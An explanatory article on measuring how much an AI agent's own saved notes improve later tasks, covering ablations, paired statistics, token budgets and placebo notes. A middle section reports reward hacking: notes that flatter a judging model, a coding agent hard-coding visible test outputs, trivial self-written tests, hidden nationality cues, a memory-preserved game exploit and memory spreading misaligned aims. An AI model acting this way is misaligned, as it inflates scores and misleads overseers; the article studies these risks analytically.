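# Measuring what an AI agent's own notes contribute to its later work

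## What are agent-written notes, and what does it mean for one to be valuable?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool (a web search, a database query, a few lines of code), reads the result, and continues until it finishes or its budget runs out. The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and these normally stay fixed during use. So an agent that spends an hour working out how a company's database behaves starts its next task without that knowledge. Notes are the usual solution. The agent saves some text during one task, and a later task begins with that text in the model's context, which is the text the model can take in at once. The notes change how the model acts by changing its input, without changing its weights.

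A note is one entry of such text, and the store is the collection of notes that persists from task to task. The writer is the model that writes a note, and the reader is the model that has the note in its context during a later task. They are often the same model. An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to scoring. The scorer grades the attempt and can be a test suite, a person, or another language model.

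Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks Claude for help with a customer-service ticket. Claude first requests a list of the files in a directory named /memories. The developer's program carries out the request and returns two file names, one for customer-service guidelines and one for refund policies. Claude opens the guidelines, which include a rule about addressing customers by their first name, and works on the ticket with that text in its context. Claude can create, edit and delete files as it works, and the files carry over to the next session. Anthropic's software also adds a standing instruction to check the directory before doing anything else.

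A store with thousands of notes needs a more sophisticated retrieval method than a small directory does. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) gives each note a title, a one-sentence description and a body. For each new task, the system finds the past tasks closest to it in meaning and adds their notes to the agent's instructions. After the attempt, a language model without access to the right answer judges whether the agent succeeded. The system then draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and adds both to the store. Because the model can judge an attempt wrongly, some stored notes can be based on incorrect grades.

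Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, puts the cycle into two equations, which in simplified notation are

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t),\, g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = W(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

At step $t$ the model $\pi_\theta$ picks an action $a_t$ based on its current input $x_t$, what it reads ($R$) from the store $M_t$, and its goals $g_t$. The write operation $W$ then updates the store using the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$. The weights $\theta$ have no time index, so all change from one task to the next comes through $M$. Du points out that this creates a feedback loop in which the agent's decisions determine what goes into the store and the store shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

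### Four notes from an invented support desk

The following case is invented. A customer-support agent answers tickets about orders and closes each one with a short report, which a judging model marks complete or incomplete. After a month its store holds four notes:

- **A.** "The order system returns search results 50 at a time. Keep asking for the next page until there is none."
- **B.** "Reports that open with a table get marked complete."
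- **C.** "Ticket 4417: the refund went to the customer's old card. Send the bank's trace number."
- **D.** "Check your work."

Note A is true, and without it the agent sees only the first 50 orders and may tell a long-standing customer that an order does not exist. Over the month, the share of reports marked complete rose from 60% to 75%, and the manager wants to know which notes, if any, contributed to the increase.

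### The counterfactual question

The question to ask of each note is what the score would have been without it. In general form, the utility of a note $n$ for a task $t$ is

$$u(n \mid t, r, c) = S(t \mid r, c, \text{with } n) - S(t \mid r, c, \text{without } n),$$

where $S$ is the score, $r$ is the reader and $c$ stands for all other conditions: the rest of the context, the tools, the number of attempts, the scorer. Everything except the note has to be the same on both sides. Scores vary from run to run, so in practice each term is an average. If the agent handles a long order history correctly in nine runs out of ten with note A and in five out of ten without it, the note's utility for that ticket is 0.4. For a password reset it is probably zero.

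*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this difference, while also holding fixed the note's position in the context and the filler text around it. In the paper's example, a writer stores a past visit to a web page that shows a project's budget. Later someone asks for the budget, and the same reader answers twice, once with the stored text and once without. Repeating the comparison with other questions gives a profile of the note's value across questions. The note has no single value, because the stored page helps a lot with the budget question and perhaps not at all with the next one.

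In this protocol, the writer never sees the later question. If it did, a positive difference would show only that a model can pass an answer along in a note. A difference of zero here means only that there was no measured change in the score. The two answers may still differ, and the note may contain a lot of useful information that the reader happened not to need.

Notes can also have negative utility. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) pairs runs with and without notes on 120 tasks in each of five domains. In formal verification, the agent solved five fewer tasks with the ReasoningBank method than without notes. With the paper's own method, it solved six more, because it solved 17 tasks it had failed without notes and failed 11 it had solved. Some of these changes are presumably due to chance, since two runs without notes would also differ.

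A rising score over time doesn't show that the notes helped, because other things change as the store fills. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which tasks arrive in a stream and the agent updates its notes after each one. The store is therefore empty for the early tasks and full by the late ones, so any other difference between early and late tasks looks like an effect of the notes. The support desk's tickets may have become easier once the holiday returns were over, or the vendor may have swapped in a stronger model in the third week. Either change would raise the score even if notes A to D had no effect.

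Extra attempts are a less obvious reason an agent's results may improve without help from its notes. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on a note-keeping method of that name, reports that an agent with no memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts at tasks on four simulated websites, but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once when given eight attempts, a difference of 9.3 percentage points with nothing carried over between tries. Many note-keeping methods run a task several times to produce material for notes, so to show that the notes help, such a method has to beat the same agent with the same number of tries and no notes. For scale, Ouyang and colleagues report success rates of 40.5% for a memoryless agent and 48.8% for their method, using one of their models on WebArena, the same family of website tasks. Their comparison addresses the counterfactual question for the store as a whole, but not for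 any single note.

### Why the writer's incentives matter

So far, we have assumed that notes are a by-product of honest work. Whether that is fair depends partly on how developers trained the agent that writes them, since training can create incentives. Here, an agent has an incentive for a behaviour when the behaviour can raise the measure that its training optimises. This does not imply that the agent has desires or awareness.

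If training rewards only the current episode's score, it doesn't directly shape how notes affect later episodes. The agents in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), for example, learn to write and reread files from task reward, but only within one episode. Other methods deliberately train across episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets a model try a task up to three times and write a reflection after each failure. An action in the first attempt is credited with that attempt's reward, plus 0.6 times the second attempt's and 0.36 times the third's, and each reflection is trained on the reward of the attempt that follows. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains models on long sequences that alternate between solving tasks and updating the context for the next ones. *UMEM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the formula above.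 It rewards a writer for how much its note improves a frozen reader's performance on three similar questions, averaging the difference between the results with and without the note.

These methods make sense, since notes are meant to help with later work. But they all reinforce any text in a note that raises the score of another episode, whether it is a fact about page limits or a tip about what the judge likes. How much such a tip can help depends on the scorer. Jiang and colleagues use games and simulated shopping, and Ye and colleagues train on exam questions with known answers, so flattering the scorer would not raise the score. A judging model that reads reports is easier to influence this way.

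Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, described the general problem years before note-keeping agents were common. Their example is a recommender system scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they become easy to predict. They call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. Their main finding is that a learner can have an incentive for a long time without acting on it, and that a change to the training procedure can cause it to start. In one test, a learner plays a game against its own past self, where defecting adds half a point now and cooperating adds a full point to the next round. Simple learners defect, as intended, when they receive credit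 only for the current round. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, many learners began to give up present reward for future reward, although the reward had not changed. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, largely prevented this in the toy tests but did not work in a simulated news recommender.

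At the support desk, the equivalent would be a note that advises sending billing disputes to the phone line, which leaves easier tickets and raises the completion rate. Such a note can be favoured even without a formal outer loop. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay that discusses these experiments, observes that engineers who tune a training set-up are themselves a kind of outer loop, though perhaps too weak to matter. A manager who keeps whichever note-taking prompt produced the best month is selecting across many episodes in the same way.

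*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive, at the moment it acts, to control later states or rewards. In one experiment, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that is graded by those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured scores were high but its code did poorly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the code was better. The method does not stop cheating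 that takes a single step, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good.

Farquhar and colleagues do not study note stores, but their method applies fairly directly if writing a note counts as a step. The step is rewarded for how useful a competent person expects the note to be, rather than for what later episodes score. A bad note that sounds good would still be rewarded. When the researchers instead computed approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and using its result, the cheating came back. In a loan-application task, the model being trained learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, where the frozen decision-maker picked it up. Ye and colleagues' reward is similar, since it also uses a frozen reader and a measured outcome. This suggests that the utility formula's with-minus-without difference is fine to measure but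 riskier to train on, at least where the scorer is easy to sway.

It is not known how often deployed agents write notes that exploit any of this. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers a more troubling version, in which one run of a model uses long-term memory to pass on its own aims to later runs, and calls that risk speculative for now. People can at least read and delete plain-text notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives this as a reason to prefer them to learning that changes the weights, but grants that text files are also easier to copy between agents.

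### What a score gain can consist of

Even when the paired comparison is clean and a note's utility is positive, the gain can consist of one or more of three things.

A note can contain transferable knowledge, which improves the actual work on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in writing, selecting or tuning the notes. Note A is a clear example because it helps with any ticket that involves a long order history, regardless of who grades the work.

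Part of a gain in score from notes can be inflation, meaning that the work did not improve to match. *SpecBench* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a coding agent was asked to build a compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The table was part of a program, not a note, and the paper finds such deliberate exploits rare, but notes full of old answers would produce the same pattern. Measuring inflation requires an independent scorer that had no part in producing or selecting the notes and that makes different mistakes from the original scorer.

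A note can also be steering content, which changes which tasks arrive, or how the agent or its scorer behaves, without making the agent more able. The advice about billing disputes, for example, changes which tasks arrive. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides some evidence for steering of the agent. It planted an exploitable flaw in the word game Wordle and had models play ten games in a row with memory kept between them. Three of the five models found the flaw, often after several ordinary games. Memory preserved the exploit, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again in later games.

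The labels can overlap because inflation describes the number, while knowledge and steering describe the text. Note B looks like steering content that causes inflation, but it may actually improve the reports. Putting a table at the top may raise the judging model's score without helping the customer, or having to fill in a table of orders may make the agent more likely to look up all of them, which would make the reports more complete. The score goes up either way, so neither the score nor the text of the note can show which is happening.

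Note C has high utility if ticket 4417 comes back, and the customer gets the right answer. On other tickets it is useless at best, and it could mislead the agent about a similar refund that went missing for a different reason. A benchmark that repeats its tasks would make C look like the best note in the store.

Unlike the other notes, Note D contains nothing the agent found out from its tickets. If it makes the agent catch real mistakes on new tickets, it meets the definition of transferable knowledge, yet a developer could have typed the same three words on the first day with the same benefit. A positive utility for D would be a reason to keep the note, but not evidence that the agent had learned anything from a month of work.

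## Does an agent do better with its notes than without them?

The most direct test is an ablation, which means removing one part of a system, here the whole store of notes, and rerunning the system with everything else unchanged. At the support desk, this would not distinguish the effect of note A from that of note B. But it requires no judgement about what any note means, so it is usually the first experiment worth running.

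### Running the comparison

Suppose the manager picks 200 past tickets that played no part in writing the notes. The agent works through each ticket twice, once with the store and once without it. Both runs need the same model version, prompt, tools, step limit, scorer and order database. If the agent issues a refund in the first run, the database will still show it when the second run starts, so the manager has to restore a saved copy before every run. This is easy to get wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one arm worked on a modified copy of the code and the other on the original, so tasks with the same name differed between the arms.

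Where the software allows it, both arms also use the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Results can still vary, because hosted models can give different outputs to identical requests and a slow web page can make an attempt fail. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran a web agent without notes three times on the same 187 shopping tasks. It solved 54% of them at least once but only 42% all three times, so the result of about one task in eight varied between runs of the same agent. A single run per arm is therefore weak evidence, and the manager should keep the result of every ticket in every run, not just each arm's average.

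### Is the difference more than luck?

Say the 200 tickets come out as follows, with one run per arm to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Solved without notes | Not solved without notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with notes** | 88 | 24 |
| **Not solved with notes** | 12 | 76 |

The agent solves 112 tickets with notes and 100 without, so the success rate rises from 50% to 56%, a net gain of 6 points. The 164 tickets that came out the same way in both arms don't favour either arm. The exact sign test (for pass-or-fail results, a version of McNemar's test) uses only the 36 that changed. If the notes had no effect, each changed ticket would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 is then

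$$p = 2\sum_{k=24}^{36}\binom{36}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{36} \approx 0.065,$$

where the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. A useless store would produce a result like this about one time in fifteen. That misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, which would have required a split of 25 to 11. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the notes do nothing, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no gain to a gain of about 12 points.

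Testing more tickets would settle the question. If the true rates are the ones in the table, a test with 200 tickets gives a p-value below 0.05 less than half the time, and the manager needs roughly 400 tickets to get one four times out of five. The number needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks, so detecting a 3-point gain with the same share of changed tickets would take about 1,600.

Pairing already helps a lot here. If the manager had used two separate batches of 200 tickets, one per arm, the same 6-point difference would have given a p-value of about 0.23. Some tickets are harder than others, and Jarmak explains that subtracting the two results ticket by ticket removes much of the variation this causes.

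*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a much clearer result from an ablation that removed a robot controller's own choice of when to consult its memory. Across 800 matched episodes, the change made 123 worse and 28 better, a net loss of 11.9 points that luck does not plausibly explain.

### What "without notes" means

Removing an agent's notes can leave other parts of the note-taking system in place. If the manager empties the notes directory but keeps the standing instruction to check it, the agent without notes wastes a step on every ticket, which makes the notes look more useful than they are.

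Removing an agent's notes but keeping the step that uses them can make the agent do much worse than one with neither. The agent in *AdaMEM* (2026) plays a text game of household chores. Before each action, it retrieves records of past attempts and writes a short strategy based on them. With the records removed but the strategy-writing step kept, the agent succeeded 34.8% of the time, while an ordinary agent with neither succeeded 45.2% of the time. Using 34.8% as the baseline would therefore overstate the records' benefit by about 10 percentage points.

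"Without notes" can also mean that the agent keeps the raw record of its past work and searches that. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for systems that answer questions about long conversation histories. On one benchmark, a GPT-5.6 model answered 17.6% of the questions correctly with no history, between 63% and 84% with eleven different memory systems, and 90% with a plain two-round search of the raw history. On a harder benchmark, two of the eleven systems beat the plain search with the same model, so processing the history is sometimes worthwhile. Both baselines are reasonable, but comparing notes with no history measures whether the past helps at all, while comparing them with the raw history measures whether it was worth turning the past into notes.

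### A growing store or a frozen one

The experimenter can let the agent keep adding notes during the test, as it would in real use, or freeze the store so that the agent can read notes but not add any.

With a growing store, the measured gain is an average over the whole period, including early tasks when the store was nearly empty. It also depends on the order of the tasks, because each note can affect what the agent does and writes next. As a result, 200 tasks in one stream provide less evidence than 200 independent observations, so careful experimenters repeat the whole stream in several orders. Failed tasks are also hard to repair. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that if a browser crashes during one task, rerunning that task later does not restore the notes that later tasks should have had. A frozen store avoids most of these problems because the tasks no longer affect each other, but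 the result then applies only to that store.

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used both designs with the household game. The agent stored a summary of each attempt and retrieved up to five for each new task. With a growing store, agents with memory solved 96 to 97.5 tasks out of 100, averaged over two streams, and the agent without memory solved 86. For the frozen test, the agent filled its store on 100 tasks and then attempted 50 held-out tasks of the same kinds. It solved 47 to 49, depending on the rule for discarding old entries, compared with 39 without memory, and needed about half as many steps.

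The paper reports p < 0.001 for the frozen test, which is too low. With 49 successes against 39, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.002, and that assumes memory turned ten failures into successes and no successes into failures. For 47 against 39, the lowest possible value is 0.008. The results are still good evidence that memory helped on these tasks, though they all come from stores built on a single stream.

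### Which tasks to include

Note A helps only with customers who have more than 50 orders. If they send one ticket in ten and the note adds 40 points on those tickets, the gain over all tickets is 4 points. Jarmak recommends reporting results both for the tasks where the store held something relevant and for the full set. In the robot experiment, the loss was 17.2 points on the ten tasks that depended on notes and 3.0 points on the other six.

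Tasks can suit the store too well. *Magnolia* (2026), a paper on an agent for computational chemistry, replays four tasks from the agent's own project with memory on and off, and takes the answer keys from the store. Runs without memory failed because the agent lacked specific facts. When the researchers supplied the decisive facts directly, the agent passed the checks that had separated the two arms, so its reasoning was not the problem. This is useful evidence that the store holds things the model doesn't know. But a store will look good on questions whose answers were taken from it, and the result doesn't show how often such questions come up.

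*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks that depend on earlier ones, with 204 episodes in 26 families. In one family, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the original note. A later episode asks the agent to send a new note to whoever should get it, but doesn't repeat the rule. The software clears the model's context between episodes, so the rule can reach the later episode only through what the agent saved. Each later episode runs both with and without access to that saved material, using the same prompt, grader, tools and seed.

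In an agent framework called Hermes, all seven models scored higher with saved material than without it, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 0.50 to 0.71. It gained about 0.3 on tasks that required remembering a fact or replacing an outdated one, but only 0.10 on tasks that required repeating a procedure. The results also depended on the framework. With saved material, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.13 higher in Hermes (±0.04 across three runs) but 0.08 lower in another framework, Agent-Zero.

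These gains are real, but PAST-Bench's design makes them likely. The later prompts leave out the decisive rule, so an agent without the saved material has little chance on that part of the task. The benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can save a fact, find it again and apply it. It gives little evidence of how much notes add to ordinary work, especially since language models generated all of the tasks.

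A report should include the scores with and without saved material as well as the gap between them, because the gap can widen while both scores fall. This happened in one of the paper's side experiments, where Xue and colleagues added a rule that forces Hermes to search its store before answering certain questions. The score with saved material fell from 0.66 to 0.55, and the score without it fell from 0.53 to 0.38, so the gap widened from 0.13 to 0.17.

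It also helps to check whether the agent opened its notes at all. In one task Jarmak describes, which was meant to test a search tool, the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool. Such a task adds only noise to the comparison. Researchers have to set the rule for excluding these tasks before they see the scores, because otherwise they could choose the rule that gives the result they want.

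### Charging the notes for their tokens

Writing and retrieving notes uses tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for. Any note in the context also makes every later call longer. An agent without notes could use the same tokens for more steps or a second attempt, and it should be allowed to do so in a fair comparison.

A second attempt can raise the success rate a lot. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 60% of the time, at least one of two would succeed $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$ of the time. Real attempts are far from independent (in the Hippo paper, eight tries instead of one added only about 9 points), so the value of retries has to be measured. Jarmak adds that the signal to retry must exist in real use, such as a failed test or a compiler error. A retry that relies on the hidden answer key gives the comparison agent help it would never have in practice.

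Hajimiri and colleagues applied this idea to three systems for web agents. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes down workflows in plain language, Agent Skill Induction (ASI) saves short Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores strategies and warnings. All three add to their stores as they work, and the agent may take up to 10 steps per task. The comparison agent keeps nothing between tasks but may take up to 15 steps. A simple rule strips duplicated text from the pages it reads. The table gives average success rates on 655 WebArena tasks, with tokens per task (in thousands) in brackets. The token counts include all tokens used by the note-keeping modules.

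| Model | No notes, 15 steps | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (73.6) | 39.3% (99.3) | 41.0% (107.3) | 39.3% (82.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90.2) | 27.0% (88.5) | 29.0% (99.8) | 24.6% (81.0) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (95.5) | 38.0% (115.0) | 40.2% (125.8) | 37.0% (101.9) |

None of the three systems beat the plain agent on average with any model. At best, they matched it while using more tokens, as AWM did on forum tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and ReasoningBank did on a separate set of office-software tasks.

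The budget is only part of the explanation, however. The paper also reports results for a plain Gemini agent with the same 10 steps as the others and no text stripping. Its success rate, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 41.4%, slightly above all three note-keeping systems. So with this model, the note-keeping systems had no average advantage even at equal steps. AWM beat the 10-step agent by 2.2 points on forum tasks, and ASI beat it by 4.0 points on a shop's administration pages. Accounting for token use changes the result in these two cases, because the extra steps brought the plain agent level on the forum and put it ahead on the administration pages.

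Most of the extra tokens AWM used went to reading workflows rather than writing them. On shopping tasks, its module for writing and retrieving workflows used only about 6,000 tokens per task. The acting model used about 64,500, compared with 48,000 for the plain 10-step agent, and Hajimiri and colleagues attribute this kind of increase to the text inserted at every step. Freezing a store of notes and reusing it for thousands of tasks would greatly reduce the writing tokens per task, but the agent would still use tokens to read the notes.

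These results may not apply to notes in general. Ouyang and colleagues reported a gain of about 8 points for ReasoningBank on the same family of tasks, using a different model and their own grading software. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already do much of the planning that such systems once supplied. The notes may also have been poor, since the judging model often recorded failed attempts as successes. The ReasoningBank comparison is less controlled than the other two because it ran on separate code with more random sampling. As the paper acknowledges, WebArena tasks seldom depend on earlier ones, so notes could well help more when an agent has to remember facts about a customer.

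An agent's score can also rise because a stronger model is writing the notes. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second model that keeps notes during a single long task and reminds the acting agent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 37.6% to 45.9% on a set of command-line tasks, but the note-keeper was Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, so the 8.3-point gain doesn't measure the effect of notes alone. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the gain was 2.4 points, though that may be because stronger agents have less to gain. The notes probably contributed something, since the full system beat a version in which the second model only gave advice.

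### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of every task. It typically describes how the code is laid out, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. A developer can write the file, or an agent can produce it by looking through the project. Unlike the notes at the support desk, these files don't contain what the agent learned from doing tasks. But they enter the context in much the same way, and the ablation is identical.

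Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects, with no context file, a model-written one or the developers' own. They also tested model-written files on 300 tasks from popular projects. In the first version of the paper, developer-written files raised the success rate by about 4% on average, while model-written files lowered it by about 2% on the lesser-known projects and 0.5% on the popular ones. They first concluded that context files tend to reduce success, but in the current version they describe both effects as marginal and not statistically significant. The files increased costs more consistently, by 20% to 23% for model-written files and up to 19% for developer-written ones.

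The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a packaging tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but they did not find the relevant files any sooner, probably because an overview of the code mostly repeats what an agent can discover by looking. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that go beyond what the project already contains.

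*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success. It tested Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with three runs per condition. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the context file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Most tasks were uninformative because the agent always passed or always failed them, regardless of what it had read.

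With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In Khatri's simulation, it would detect even a true 30-point gain only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point gain would take about 120 to 200 tasks. (This fits the figure of 400 for 6 points at the support desk.) Extra runs of the same tasks seem well worth having when new tasks are scarce, since going from three runs to ten in the same simulation raised the chance of detecting a 15-point gain from 13% to 58%. Khatri, however, concludes that extra runs barely help.

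Some benefits may also not show up in the success rate. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% faster, but didn't solve more tasks. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it is based on five tasks, but it is what one would expect from an accurate and specific warning.

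### What the whole-store comparison leaves open

Suppose the manager runs the larger test with the same budget for both arms and finds that 80 tickets are solved only with notes and 20 only without them. The store clearly raises the completion rate, but the manager still doesn't know which notes to keep. Note A might account for all 80 gains and note C for all 20 losses, so deleting C would improve the store. A difference near zero could also result from a mixture of good and bad notes.

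The manager also doesn't know whether customers got better help. The same judging model grades both arms, so if note B inflates the grades, that counts as a gain, and more tickets would only make the estimate of the inflated gain more precise. A test that gives both arms the same tickets would also entirely miss the effect of the advice to send billing disputes to the phone line.

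## Is it the content of the notes that helps, or only the presence of extra text?

Even if the manager's larger test shows a clear gain from the store, the agent may not have learned anything from its old tickets. Removing the store takes away the information in the notes, but it also changes the prompt, which becomes shorter and loses its heading about lessons from past work. Either change could affect the score. The heading might make the agent check its replies more carefully regardless of the text under it, or a long block of notes might distract the agent from the ticket.

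The solution is to replace the notes instead of removing them. A placebo note is text that takes the place of a real note but should carry no useful information for the task. With a third arm that uses placebo notes, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{placebo}})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{placebo}} - S_{\text{none}})}_{\text{presence of text}}.$$

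If the agent completes 50% of tickets without notes, 53% with placebo notes and 56% with its real notes, only half of the 6-point gain comes from the content of the notes. But this split depends on which placebo is used.

### Choosing a replacement

Experimenters use five main replacements, listed here from the crudest to the most specific:

| Replacement | Example at the support desk | What a drop from the real notes reflects |
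|---|---|---|
| Blank file | The notes file exists but is empty | Loss of all the text, while the file and the instruction to read it stay |
| Irrelevant text | A short paragraph about the weather | Loss of notes about work, though the length may differ too |
| Length-matched irrelevant text | Weather reports with the same number of tokens as the notes | Loss of notes about work, at the same length |
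| Notes from another task | The notes of a hotel's booking desk | Loss of information about this job, while the style and general advice stay |
| One altered fact | Note C with "new card" in place of "old card" | Loss of that single fact |

The altered fact gives the most specific evidence because we can predict the mistake it would cause. If ticket 4417 comes back and the agent relies on note C, it should direct the customer to the wrong card. If its reply stays the same, the agent either missed the fact or checked the order database instead.

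None of these replacements is perfectly neutral. A blank file can make the agent take extra steps, as the emptied notes directory did earlier. The hotel's notes may include good general advice, which would make the real notes look less valuable than they are. They may also mislead the agent, which would make the real notes look more valuable than they are. It therefore helps to run at least two kinds of placebo. Each should go exactly where the real notes were, since position alone can affect the result.

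### Swapping notes in the middle of a task

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* provides one of the cleanest comparisons. Its agents write files for themselves during a single long task, and the software periodically clears their context so that they have to continue from those files. Just after the first reset, the researchers made three copies of the run. One kept its files, another kept the file names but lost the contents, and the third received files of the same length from a different task in the same environment. The copies were otherwise identical, including the task state, random state and remaining budget.

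Replacing the agent's notes with blank files lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 points across four environments, and replacing them with transplanted files lowered it by 11.5. Both replacements lowered success in every environment. Blank files lowered it most in Shop (29.4 points), where the agent makes six purchases that depend on one another and loses the transcript between them. Transplanted files lowered it most in DeepResearch (16.7 points), where the agent collects evidence from many searches before it answers a question.

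On average, then, most of the benefit came from information about the specific task, but the environments differed. In Shop, the agent lost 29 points with blank files and less than 16.7 with transplanted ones, so another shopper's files preserved at least 12 points. Perhaps they contained procedures that work for any shopper. In the other three environments together, the agent lost an average of 9.0 points with blank files and at least 9.8 with transplanted ones (calculated from the reported averages and maxima). There, the wrong notes were no better than empty files and may have been slightly worse.

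These files hold the current state of one unfinished task, such as which items the agent has already bought. That makes them closer to note C than to note A, and an agent would probably do worse without them. The experiment shows that the method works, but it doesn't measure how much content matters when notes carry over to new tasks.

### Giving a coding agent an irrelevant passage

*VibeMemBench* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests notes from earlier tasks on 111 coding tasks. Each task has a note from the same project's history that had helped a different model. Three models attempted every task four times in each of three conditions: with no note, with the real note, and with a fixed passage of everyday sentences, such as "There is a cat sleeping on the sofa." The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps per attempt in brackets.

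| Model | No note | Real note | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 67.1% (50.3) | 67.1% (47.6) | 63.7% (47.1) |
| glm-5 | 55.0% (77.1) | 57.4% (66.2) | 54.3% (69.3) |
| kimi-k2.7-code | 69.8% (56.0) | 74.3% (53.8) | 69.1% (55.9) |

The models scored 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points lower with the irrelevant passage than with no note, though the 95% intervals all include zero (−8.1 to +1.4, −5.6 to +4.1 and −5.2 to +3.8). The paper concludes that extra text alone doesn't reproduce the gains from real notes. That seems right, but the intervals for the real notes also include zero, so it isn't clear how much they helped, if at all. The direct comparison between real notes and the passage is more informative. The models scored 3.4, 3.1 and 5.2 points higher with the real notes, so the direction is at least consistent.

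The step counts show more clearly why a placebo is worth running. All three models took fewer steps with the real note, which *VibeMemBench* presents as a benefit of the notes. But with deepseek-v4-pro, the placebo passage about the cat saved slightly more steps than the real note. With glm-5, it saved 7.8 steps and the real note saved 10.9. For these two models, most of the saving apparently did not depend on the note's content.

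The paper acknowledges that the passage is not matched to the real notes in length. If the real notes are longer, the comparison still mixes the effect of content with that of length. Intervals that include zero also don't show that the passage was harmless, since the one for deepseek-v4-pro allows a loss of 8 points. Showing that a placebo has no effect requires an equivalence test. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) use one in their tests of robots in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. They add a pointless detour to the robot's history and count it as harmless only if the whole 90% interval for its effect lies within a margin they set in advance.

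Experiments that delete part of a note also need a control, because removing any text may help. When existing memory systems supplied the notes for the same coding tasks, the text averaged 65 lines in the cases where it lowered the score, and half of it contained what looked like stray instructions from old tasks. The researchers suspected that these instructions were misleading the models. Deleting the suspicious lines in 62 such cases recovered an average of 0.60 successes per four attempts, while deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the amount of text.

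### When scrambled notes work as well as real ones

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar range of replacements on four note-keeping methods. It distinguishes raw records (step-by-step logs of past attempts) from condensed notes (short lessons that a model draws from such logs). Replacing the raw records often lowered performance substantially. In the text game of household chores, a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B normally succeeded 78.4% of the time, but only 47.8% when its reference records came from unrelated tasks. Replacing the team's condensed notes with strings of symbols barely changed its success rate, which was 77.6%.

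ReasoningBank, which stores only condensed notes, produced the strangest result. Deleting the notes lowered the success rate in all four groups of website tasks. Yet the agent did about as well as usual when the researchers corrupted the notes, replaced them with remarks about literature and art, or filled the space with symbols. At face value, this means that the agent benefits from having a block of text under a heading about past experience and that what the text says hardly matters, which is roughly what Zhao and colleagues conclude.

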